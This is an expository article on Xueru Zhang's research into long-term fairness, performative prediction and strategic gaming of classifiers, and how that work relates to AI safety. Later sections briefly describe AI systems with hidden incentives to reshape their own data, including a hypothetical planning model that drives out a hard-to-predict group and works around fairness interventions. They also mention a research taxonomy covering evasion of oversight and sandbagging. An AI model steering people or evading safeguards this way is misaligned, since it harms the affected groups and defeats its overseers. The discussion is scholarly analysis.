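# Xueru Zhang's research on long-term fairness and its relation to AI safety

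## Xueru Zhang, fairness research and alignment research

Xueru Zhang is a computer scientist at The Ohio State University who studies machine learning systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Her main subject is algorithmic fairness, which covers how to tell whether such a system treats one group worse than another and what to do if it does. She earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan under Mingyan Liu. On her homepage, she describes her aim as learning systems that are "aligned with social norms and reliable in dynamic environments". Fairness tests usually look at one batch of decisions, but Zhang is more interested in what happens afterwards, as people react to the decisions, their reactions become part of the next batch of training data, and the retrained system decides again. Long-term fairness means how groups fare after many such rounds.

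AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research, a large part of it, aims to get them to pursue what people actually want. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that change the world around them while their objectives ignore the change, and Zhang has worked out what happens in some simple cases. Whether her results carry over to AI safety depends on exactly what her models of this feedback loop include.

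### The loop

Take a bank that screens loan applicants with a model. In year $t$ the applicants make up a population $P_t$, which in mathematical terms is a probability distribution over their features (income, debts, payment record), the group they belong to and whether they would repay. The bank trains a model $f_t$ on data from this population, and $f_t$ approves some applicants and turns down others. Someone who gets a loan and repays it ends the year with a better credit record. Someone who defaults ends it with a worse one. Of the people the bank turns down, some pay off debts, some open accounts they don't need because it lifts their score, and some never apply again. So next year's applicants differ from this year's, partly because of $f_t$. Zhang, in *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, a talk of February 2025, writes the step like this:

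$$P_{t+1} \sim \mathbb{T}_t(P_t, f_t)$$

The next population, $P_{t+1}$, depends on the current one and on the model through a transition $\mathbb{T}_t$. The bank then trains $f_{t+1}$ on data from $P_{t+1}$, and the process repeats.

A deployment-induced shift is the part of the change that comes from using the model. A recession also changes the pool of applicants, but that change is not deployment-induced because the bank did not cause it. Performative prediction is a framework that also starts from the observation that the data distribution depends on the deployed model. Nearly all the difficulty is in knowing $\mathbb{T}_t$. The bank has data on $P_t$ and can inspect $f_t$, but it can learn how people respond only by observing them. A theorist has to assume how they will respond, so results about long-term fairness are only as reliable as that assumption.

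Zhang's examples in the talk come from outside lending. She cites a 2011 study by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover of a Colombian welfare programme, where people manipulated their data to qualify. She also quotes Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who argued in 2003 that option pricing theory came to fit the market because market participants adopted it and prices moved towards its predictions. People's responses made the data less reliable in Colombia but made the theory more accurate in the options market. Because a feedback loop can make a model more accurate, accuracy alone is a poor sign of whether the loop is doing harm.

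### Group fairness constraints

A group fairness constraint is a rule that some statistic of a model's decisions be equal across groups. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates:

$$\Pr(\text{approve} \mid A) = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid B)$$

Equal opportunity asks for equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}, A) = \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}, B)$$

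Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, only 30 would. Without any of the rules, the bank approves 50 people in A, of whom 48 would repay, and 20 in B, of whom 18 would. In the table, the bank's decisions for A stay the same, and it approves more people in B until each rule holds.

| Rule | Loans in B | Approval rate, A and B | Approval rate among those who would repay, A and B |
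|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (18 repay, 2 default) | 50% and 20% | 80% and 60% |
| Equal opportunity | 30 (24 repay, 6 default) | 50% and 30% | 80% and 80% |
| Demographic parity | 50 (30 repay, 20 default) | 50% and 50% | 80% and 100% |

Under demographic parity, the bank has to make 50 loans in a group where only 30 people would repay, so at least 20 loans go bad. It could satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but only by approving 24 people who would repay and 26 who wouldn't, while rejecting six who would repay. Equal opportunity alone costs the bank less here. In practice, though, the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate the rate that equal opportunity is meant to equalize.

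Both formulas use $P_t$ and $f_t$ but not $P_{t+1}$, so a model can pass its fairness test every year while the gap between the groups grows. In group B, twenty defaults damage twenty credit records and thirty repaid loans improve thirty others, but whether the group as a whole is better off a year later depends on $\mathbb{T}_t$.

### The 2025 talk and the NSF programme

Zhang's talk divides safety into four parts. Safe training means that a model learns reliably even when its inputs are noisy, wrong or manipulated. Safe deployment means that it still works when the data it is used on differ from the data it learned from, which she writes as $P_{train} \neq P_{test}$. Safe perception is her term for alignment with social values. Safe downstream effects means that the model's decisions induce desirable and safe behaviour in people, and the transition equation belongs to this part. A tester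 can check the first three against a fixed dataset, but downstream effects appear only after the model has been in use for a while.

Her list of research tasks includes "examining long-term impact of short-term safety assurance". She does not define short-term assurance in the slides, but a group fairness constraint and a proof that a classifier tolerates small errors in its inputs both fit the phrase well. Each is a guarantee about the present population, so it may no longer hold if the deployed model changes the people it is used to assess.

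Zhang gave the talk on 26 February 2025 at a workshop on safe AI at the University of Pennsylvania. The agenda from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists her among the principal investigators of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered 20 million dollars over two years. Zhang's project was not among the first eleven awards NSF announced, so it was probably funded in the second round, which closed in January 2024.

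The call is mostly about robustness, rare events and reliability under uncertainty, but at one point it lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the silent failures that developers must prevent. That is close to what alignment researchers call reward misspecification, a gap between the objective a system trains on and what its designers want. The call also required applicants to state the environmental assumptions under which their safety properties would hold. This is difficult for the feedback loop Zhang studies, because the environment consists of people who respond to the system.

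Her concerns were a minority interest at the workshop. In the resulting report, *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) write that most of the programme's investigators come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. They group the participants' definitions of safety by whether they concern the states a system can enter (a car never exceeds the speed limit), adversaries who attack it, or the people who interact with it. They say little about feedback over many rounds. They warn designers to expect users who game systems, and they ask how to measure safety when people and machines adapt to each other, but they go no further.

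Zhang herself uses the word "safety" to describe this work, and a programme with philanthropic backers known for funding research on AI risk accepted it. Her slides, homepage and lab page contain no statement on catastrophic risk or loss of control, the alignment field's largest worries, and they give no basis for attributing a view to her. The page of her lab, the ETHIC Lab, does show the group moving towards alignment and safety research, since the profiles of seven of its nine doctoral students mention alignment or the safety of AI models.

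### Where fairness and alignment research differ

Fairness research is part of AI ethics, and most comparisons are between AI ethics as a whole and AI safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, extending a collection they had made for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). Injustice, disparity between groups and lack of recourse (a rejected applicant has no way to get the decision changed) appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar data in the safety papers.

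The fields also explain failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that carry old inequities into software. Much alignment work locates the problem in the model itself, which may deceive its overseers or seek power. The model in Zhang's loop has no aims beyond fitting its data, and any strategic behavior comes from the applicants.

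This difference is easy to miss when papers are sorted by keyword, as Roytburg and Miller did. Their safety keywords include "strategic manipulation", which they group under deception and evasion of oversight, along with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The same phrase appears in the title of Zhang's 2022 paper on fairness interventions, where it refers to manipulation by people who want a favourable decision. A keyword search would score such a paper as partly about safety because it uses the same phrase in a different sense.

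Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticize the safety field's way of assigning blame on different grounds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* compares this definition with real failures and finds it too narrow. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that managers had a tool for monitoring the test drivers but rarely used it, and the official cause was the company's safety culture. The 2016 paper also discusses negative side effects, which are changes that a system causes but its objective does not account for. Raji and Dobbe point out that whoever controls a system may know about the harm to less powerful people and accept it, so some harms do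 not depart from anyone's intention. A lender that sees its model shutting one district out of credit, and continues because the loans are profitable, fits their account much better than the 2016 one.

In Zhang's work, "long-term" means over many rounds of decisions and retraining, which could take a lender ten years and a recommendation system a month. The term implies nothing about how capable the model is. This usage can cause confusion because it fits neither pattern in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's analysis, where ethics papers have long dealt with tangible harms and safety papers mostly address possible future risks from AI capabilities.

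Zhang's methods and venues are not typical of either AI ethics or AI safety. Ethics papers typically involve participatory work with affected people, which is nearly absent from safety. Safety researchers specialise in methods such as analysing a network's internal computations or monitoring a language model's written reasoning. Zhang mostly uses probability and game theory. The ethics field has its own conferences, FAccT and AIES, whereas safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its researchers circulate much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Most of the papers on Zhang's homepage, whose news stops in late 2023, appeared at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and none appeared at FAccT or AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison takes its ethics sample from those two conferences, so it misses mathematical fairness research like hers.

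Neither study measured which funders support which research. Roytburg and Miller think the safety field has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing the risk of human extinction as a moral priority. Open Philanthropy has close ties to that movement. One anecdote comes from Zhang's own department, where her colleague Huan Sun won two Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety, according to TDAI (2025), the university's data analytics institute. On her homepage, Zhang thanks NSF, Cisco, a clinical research centre and a children's hospital. But the NSF programme also links her indirectly to Open Philanthropy.

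### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled every author as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp. People are most likely to quote this figure, but it is weaker evidence of a divide than it sounds, because the calculation apparently either drops the mixed authors or assigns them to a side. Mixed authors matter most for judging how separate the fields are, and they make up 51% of the authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. The three percentages fit together exactly if the count contains authors from only two camps.

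They also measured how many pairs of authors are connected within five steps of co-authorship. The figure is 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, and 15.0% for pairs of two ethics authors. Oddly, ethics researchers are therefore slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers, which looks more like one dense network beside a scattered one than like two closed groups. The separation between the fields is probably real, since randomly relabelling the authors would connect 21.5% of the mixed pairs, but it is weaker than the headline result suggests.

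Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each ethics and safety paper for how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. These figures are hard to judge without a comparison, because most papers in most fields ignore neighbouring fields. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. In a check of 272 papers, initial agreement was modest (0.48 and 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements.

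They call good-faith work on a shared problem "critical bridging." Their more useful finding for Zhang's case is that none of the 59 critical bridging papers deals with robustness and adversarial resilience, a topic of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. People who connect the two fields talk about values and governance. But both fields also study distribution shift, safety researchers because it lowers performance and ethics researchers because it lowers fairness. A result about how retraining affects a population would interest both, though it is the kind of technical work on which they rarely collaborate.

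### One field or two

The practical argument for joining the fields is that keeping them apart wastes effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who don't read each other's work rediscover each other's concepts and build safeguards that conflict. In one of their examples, methods for reducing toxic text from language models turned out to bias the models against marginalised groups. A team that thinks only about safety would ship that fix and count it as progress. Roytburg and Miller go further and hold that a truly safe system must also be just. That is a claim about what safety means, so it will not persuade anyone who defines safety more narrowly.

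Two old objections to merging fairness and alignment research don't apply to Zhang's work. Ethics researchers say that attention to extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now, but Zhang studies loans and hiring. Engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a training run, but her fairness rules are already equations. A better reason for caution is that a forced merger could weaken two fields that do well separately, or let one adopt the other's concerns only for show. For this reason, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only that the fields should share problems, not that they should merge their communities or worldviews.

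The same feedback loop can describe two different problems. A lender that refits its model every year takes $P_t$ as given and picks the $f_t$ that does best on it. The resulting change in the population is a by-product. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that would choose $f_t$ for its effect on $P_{t+1}$, for instance to make people easier to predict or please. Such a system satisfies the same equation but behaves quite differently, so a theorem about the lender may not hold for it.

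## How fairness rules can backfire when decisions change the population

Zhang's work on long-term fairness mostly concerns a lender that considers only the current applicants each year. She and her co-authors studied what happens to two groups if that lender also obeys a group fairness constraint every year. The answer depends on how people respond to the decisions. One paper isolates the effect of people leaving, and another isolates the effect of people becoming more or less qualified. A third examines whether the point where the process settles is fair.

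### When badly served people leave

Speech recognition is the opening example of Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. Products such as Alexa understand native speakers better than non-native ones. If non-native speakers give up on the product, the next round of training data contains fewer of their voices, and it gets worse for those who remain. The model tracks $N_k(t)$, the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$:

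$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\pi_k(\theta_k(t)) + \beta_k$$

For each group $k$, $\beta_k$ is the number of new arrivals per round, $\theta_k(t)$ is the score threshold the system applies, and $\pi_k$ is the fraction of users who stay. In the main version, fewer members of a group stay when the system makes more errors on that group.

Each round, the operator picks the thresholds that minimise errors over everyone currently in the system. If it can choose the two thresholds freely, each group gets the one that suits it best, regardless of group size. A fairness constraint links the thresholds. Under demographic parity, the operator can't raise one without raising the other, because the acceptance rates have to match. Equal opportunity and a rule that both groups face the same threshold have the same effect. The operator then has to compromise, and the larger a group's share of users, the closer the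 compromise is to what suits that group.

If group A keeps more of its users in the first round, its share rises, the thresholds move towards A's best value and away from B's, and B loses users faster. Zhang and colleagues prove that under these conditions the ratio between the groups keeps moving in the direction it first moved. In their simulations, a group could dwindle even when it had more new arrivals than the other.

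The paper's description of groups "diminishing entirely" slightly overstates what its equation implies. If retention stabilizes, group $k$ levels off at $\beta_k/(1-\pi_k)$ users, where $\beta_k$ is the number of arrivals per round and $\pi_k$ is the retention rate. That number is above zero as long as anyone arrives. With 100 arrivals per round in each group, and retention of 99% in A and 50% in B, A ends with 10,000 users and B with 200. A model trained on that data would learn very little about B.

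The proof assumes that the system starts nearly empty and that the distribution of features within each group stays fixed. If decisions also slowly change the features, the decline can speed up. The researchers used simulated groups and Adult, a standard set of census records labelled by whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Nobody leaves in the Adult data, so they added departures using the equation.

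They propose requiring equal error rates in both groups instead. People then leave both groups at the same rate, and the ratio stays at $\beta_A/\beta_B$. But if the model predicts one group less accurately than the other, the operator has to serve the group that is easier to predict worse than it could. The constraint also works only if people leave because of errors. A rejected loan applicant may leave even though the rejection was correct. More generally, they advise equalising whatever makes people leave, which requires the operator to know what that is.

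### When decisions change who is qualified

In Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, nobody leaves. Each person is either qualified or not, the lender sees only a score, and its decision affects whether the person is qualified next time. Let $\alpha_t$ be the qualified share of a group, $g_1$ the probability that a qualified person stays qualified, and $g_0$ the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Then

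$$\alpha_{t+1} = g_0(1-\alpha_t) + g_1\alpha_t$$

and if $g_0$ and $g_1$ stay constant, the share settles at $g_0/(1-g_1+g_0)$. The table is an illustration with invented numbers. It starts from a group that is 50% qualified and shows two ways the group could respond when the lender makes acceptance easier.

| Response to easier acceptance | $g_1$ | $g_0$ | Qualified share after one year | Share at which it settles |
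|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Encourages effort | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Breeds complacency | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.20 |

Now suppose that a second group stays at 0.67, and that a fairness rule makes the lender accept more people from the first. This rule closes the gap of 0.17 between the groups if acceptance encourages effort, but widens it to 0.47 if acceptance makes people complacent. After one year, the difference between the two cases is still fairly small.

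In the full model, $g_0$ and $g_1$ are averages over accepted and rejected people, so they change with the threshold. Under a fairness rule, each threshold depends on the qualified shares of both groups. Zhang and colleagues call the two responses the "leg-up" effect and the "lack of motivation" effect. They prove three main results about demographic parity and equal opportunity.

- If the groups have the same score distributions but respond differently to decisions, both rules narrow the gap (or leave it alone) when the leg-up effect dominates. Both widen it or leave it alone when lack of motivation dominates. In either case, the worse-off group stays worse off.
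- If the groups respond identically but unqualified people in one group tend to get lower scores, equal opportunity narrows the gap under the leg-up effect, provided that a repaid loan earns enough relative to the cost of a default. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse which group is behind.
- If the groups would have ended up equally qualified without any rule, either rule pushes them apart whenever qualified or unqualified people's scores are distributed differently in the two groups.

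These results assume that the lender knows exactly how scores relate to qualification and that the process has only one resting point. The second assumption holds if decisions have a limited effect on people, but even then the shares may never settle. A simulation based on COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, covered 125 combinations of responses for each pattern of effects. When lack of motivation dominated, the shares oscillated endlessly in 29% of the combinations.

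The paper also offers alternatives to the constraint. A lender that accepts lower profits now can raise the qualified share in both groups by being more lenient if the leg-up effect dominates and stricter if lack of motivation does. It can also support people after the decision, for example by training borrowers. Raising any of the probabilities of becoming or staying qualified always raises the qualified share at which a group settles, so support is safer for a lender that doesn't know which effect dominates.

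### Stable models can still be unfair

Both papers study where a process of repeated decisions ends up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory of such end points. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data distribution that results from deploying it, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $Z$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

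$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model minimises this quantity. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ meets a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The distribution on the right stays fixed while $\theta$ varies, as it does when a bank refits its model to last year's data. Retraining therefore leaves a stable model unchanged. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model, repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

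In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the stable and optimal models differ. People come in two types, $X=1$ and $X=-1$, and an event happens to them with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The model forecasts $\tfrac12+\theta X$, so $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. The stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable model forecasts 75% for the first type, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model's average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated forecasts make people more predictable.

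Stability is thus a weak guarantee even for accuracy. In *Performative Prediction*, their review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never contradict it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a predictor that is stable because its forecasts match outcomes perfectly, yet has the highest possible performative risk.

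Zhang and three co-authors found that stable models need not be fair (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In their paper, *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, the next population depends on both the current population and the model, as in Zhang's transition equation. A 2024 preprint of the paper, by Jin, Liu and colleagues, has a numerical example. Everyone in group A has the value 1, everyone in group B has the value 0, and the model predicts a single number for everyone. When 70% of people are in A, the best prediction is 0.7. The squared error is then 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B, and a tenth of the difference moves from B's share of the population to A's. With each round of retraining, the amount by which A's share exceeds 50% grows by a fifth, so B is gone after six rounds. The model then predicts 1 for everyone left and is both stable and perfectly accurate.

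In a second example, people game the model, and those in group A can do it much more effectively. The model raises its threshold to compensate. At the stable point, it classifies everyone in A and 88% of people in B correctly.

Adding a standard fairness method to each round of retraining can prevent the process from settling. One common method penalises differences between the groups' losses, but this can remove the convexity that the convergence proof relies on. Another method, distributionally robust optimisation, trains on the worst plausible mix of groups. In Jin and colleagues' example, this makes the model alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, because each correction changes which group is worse off.

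Their main remedy adds the squares of the groups' losses to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\sum_s p_s\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the overall loss, $p_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_s$ are the share and loss of group $s$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes high losses count more without breaking convexity. A second version squares each individual's loss, so it doesn't require group labels, and a third gives more weight to groups with high losses in the previous round. All three converge to a stable point if the population's reaction is weak enough, but a larger $\rho$ makes that condition stricter.

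For the group-level penalty, they also prove that a small $\rho$ reduces the loss gap by an amount proportional to $p_A p_B$, the product of the group shares, which is 0.25 for two equal groups and about 0.02 when one group has shrunk to 2%. Other things equal, a weak penalty therefore helps least when a group has nearly vanished. The guarantee also doesn't cover the example where B disappears, because it holds only if two different populations become more alike when the same model is deployed on both, and in that example the difference between them stays the same.

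Jin and colleagues report mixed results, shown as plots. On simulated data with two groups, all three methods reduced the loss gap over 30 rounds, and reweighting worked best. On real credit records, the group penalty and reweighting barely changed the final gap, which stayed near 0.047. The individual-level penalty lowered it to roughly 0.03, but the overall loss rose from 0.625 towards 0.65. In the preprint, Jin and colleagues tried a small neural network on images of handwritten digits, where the theory doesn't apply. The gap shrank, but two of the three methods became unstable at one setting.

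### Simulated dynamics

All of these experiments take a dataset collected at one point in time and use a formula to simulate how the population responds. The 2020 paper used real credit scores of Black and white borrowers, but the data doesn't record whether getting a loan made anyone more or less likely to repay. The simulations can show that the mathematics works with realistic starting points, but not that people respond as assumed.

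Zhang and colleagues reply that their results agree with research on loan repayment, which found that training and good leadership in borrower groups improve repayment. This supports their uncontroversial claim that helping people raises the share of people who are qualified, but it doesn't test their more surprising claim that a fairness rule can widen a gap. Testing that would require finding a population in which acceptance makes people less likely to stay qualified.

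The problem is common in the field. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), researchers typically propose a model of the dynamics for one domain, show that unfairness develops in it, and suggest a policy to fix it. Some study only a single step of feedback, arguing that other influences may dominate over longer periods. This is a serious worry for results about where a process settles, since a recession or a new competitor may arrive long before then. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed building the dynamics from real-world measurements in future work, but the 2026 paper still simulates them.

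The theorems show that a rule can be fair each year and still be unfair in the long run. They don't show how often fairness rules backfire, which is an empirical question. A lender could begin to answer it by comparing the later credit records of applicants who scored just above and just below its threshold. These applicants are nearly alike, so a difference in their later repayment would suggest which effect dominates, at least near the threshold.

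### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot will probably knock it over. The lender in the 2020 model has a similar objective. It gains from each repaid loan, loses from each default and gets nothing from a rejection, but its objective doesn't include the share of people who will be qualified next year. Better prediction wouldn't help, because the model already assumes the lender knows exactly how scores relate to qualification. Amodei and colleagues also describe wrong objectives as harmful "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Zhang and her co-authors don't present their results as side effects, but the results fit the definition.

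The remedies proposed for side effects fit lending less well. One proposal is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A lender has no such neutral option, because rejecting applicants also changes them. A penalty on all change would also discourage loans that improve borrowers' circumstances. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the world already reflects human preferences to some degree. That assumption is doubtful for a credit market with large inherited gaps between groups. Side-effect research has mostly dealt with machines acting in physical or simulated spaces, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists decision-support systems as a future direction.

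### Systems with a reason to change their data

A change in the population can improve a model's performance, whereas breaking the vase does nothing for the robot. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The term in the title refers to a distributional shift caused by deploying the system. They call an incentive present if causing the shift would improve the system's performance, hidden if the system learns as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

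One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated in the past were collecting the benefits, so they tended to survive, and cooperation spread even though the designers hadn't changed the reward. In a simulated news recommender, the same training method raised accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift further. Moving learners between copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

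In Zhang's models, the incentive can be present, but the decision-maker is short-sighted and doesn't act on it. In the example where group B disappears, retraining starts with an average loss of 0.21 and reaches zero once B has gone, with a total loss of about 0.78. A system that planned ahead could predict 1 from the start. It would lose more in the first round (0.30), but B would be gone after three rounds instead of six, and the total loss would be 0.60. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first route to a low loss learning and the second steering. The retrained model only learns, but B still disappears.

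Short-sightedness is therefore not enough to prevent harm. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that hiding an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally. The interventions that Zhang studies, such as a different constraint or support for borrowers, are useful when the lender is short-sighted, but they might fail with a system that plans ahead, because it could look for ways around them.

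Whether planning ahead makes things worse depends on how the population changes. A lender whose decisions affect who is qualified may accept lower profits now to have more qualified borrowers in several years. But if people leave, planning ahead gives the lender a reason to drive out those whose repayment is hardest to predict.

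## When people game a classifier

People may react to a decision after receiving it, by leaving or by becoming more or less qualified. They may also prepare for it, as when an applicant who knows that a lender looks at credit scores tries to raise their score before applying. Strategic classification means learning a decision rule when people spend money or effort changing their features to get a favourable decision. It is a case of performative prediction, because the choice of rule affects the data.

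Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes the standard version as a game with a fixed order of moves. The decision-maker commits to a rule $f$ and announces it. Each person, whose true features are $x$, then reports the features $\hat{x}$ that bring the most value after costs:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'}\,\big[\text{value}(f(x')) - \text{cost}(x, x')\big]$$

The decision-maker sees only $\hat{x}$, the features people report once they know the rule. It therefore needs a rule that is accurate on those features, which may differ from the rule that is most accurate on people's original features.

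Suppose a bank's credit score runs from 0 to 100, and people with at least 60 repay. The bank sets its threshold at 60. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and each extra point costs $100, so applicants will pay for up to ten points. Everyone who starts between 50 and 59 moves up to 60 and gets a loan. If they raised their scores by opening credit accounts they don't need, they are no more likely to repay than before, and the bank loses money on them. The bank can raise the threshold to 70. Only people who started at 60 or above will reach that, so the bank's decisions are accurate again. But everyone who started between 60 and 69 now has to spend up to $1,000 on raising their score to get a loan they would have repaid anyway.

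The bank's response would be a mistake if people had raised their scores by paying off debts and become reliable borrowers as a result. They would then have become good customers in order to meet the threshold of 60, and at 70 they would give up. Gaming changes only the measured features, while improvement changes the true outcome. The bank can't tell from the score which has happened.

### Fairness rules and cheating

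*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) studies pure gaming. Its main example is a student who can pay someone qualified to sit an exam for them. The cheater's score is a random draw from the scores of qualified students. The fee doesn't depend on how many points the cheater gains, and nobody knows the score in advance. Each student knows their own fee, but the school knows only how fees vary across a group. Qualified students gain nothing by paying an impostor, so only unqualified students cheat.

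If admission has a value of 1, an unqualified student cheats when the fee is no higher than the gain in the chance of admission:

$$\Delta(\theta) = F_0(\theta) - F_1(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, and $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the shares of unqualified and qualified students who score below it. The table uses invented numbers. Scores are normally distributed, with an average of 40 for unqualified students and 60 for qualified students, and a standard deviation of 10 for both groups. Fees are spread evenly between zero and the full value of admission, and 30% of students are qualified.

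| Threshold | Chance of passing honestly, if unqualified | Chance of passing by cheating | Unqualified students who cheat | Qualified share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 100% | 16% | 33% |
| 50 | 16% | 84% | 68% | 37% |
| 54.2 | 8% | 72% | 64% | 39% |
| 68 | 0.3% | 21% | 21% | 66% |

Cheating peaks when the threshold is 50, where the two score curves cross. If the threshold is much lower, most people get in without cheating, and if it is much higher, even impostors usually fail.

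In this example, the school gains as much from a qualified student as it loses from an unqualified one. If it ignores cheating, it sets the threshold at 54.2 and expects 80% of the students it admits to be qualified, but only 39% are. If it anticipates cheating, its best threshold is about 68. That threshold and the students' response to it form the equilibrium of the game. Cheating falls by two thirds, but the school admits only 21% of qualified students, down from 72%.

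Zhang and colleagues prove that anticipating manipulation always reduces it if the school's marginal loss from cheating doesn't shrink as cheating becomes more rewarding. When gains and losses are equal, the threshold rises for a mostly unqualified group and falls for a mostly qualified one, which can widen the gap between them. In their experiment with real US credit scores, the gap in acceptance rates between white and Black applicants who would repay was 0.136 when the lender ignored manipulation and 0.355 when it anticipated it. The gap reached 0.556 when they also made manipulation easier for Black applicants. They had no data on how difficult manipulation really is, so these figures depend on the distributions of difficulty they chose.

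A fairness constraint moves the thresholds, and its effect on cheating depends on where they land relative to the peak. If it brings the threshold in the table down from 68 to 50, cheating rises from 21% to 68% of unqualified students. If it brings the threshold all the way down to 30, cheating falls to 16%. The theorems give conditions for several patterns:

- One group cheats more and the other less. This happens, for example, when one group is large and highly qualified and the other is mostly unqualified. The large group's threshold rises slightly towards its peak, while the small group's threshold drops right past its own.
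- Both groups cheat less. This can happen when both are mostly qualified but the larger one only barely. The larger group's threshold moves away from the peak, and the smaller group's jumps over it.
- Both groups cheat more. This is possible when manipulation is so cheap or rewarding that the school's objective has several local peaks, because the constraint can then move both thresholds in the same direction.

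In one case in the credit-score experiments, fairness rules encouraged both Black and Hispanic applicants to game the classifier. For white and Asian applicants, demographic parity and equal opportunity could have opposite effects. A lender therefore can't predict the effect on gaming just from knowing that it has adopted a fairness rule.

A lender that doesn't anticipate manipulation may make more money with a fairness constraint than without one. Its unconstrained thresholds are optimal only if applicants are honest, and the constraint may happen to offset part of the error from ignoring manipulation. In one experiment, an equal opportunity constraint raised the lender's utility slightly, from 0.181 to 0.201 on Asian applicants and from 0.396 to 0.397 on white applicants.

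### Cheating or studying

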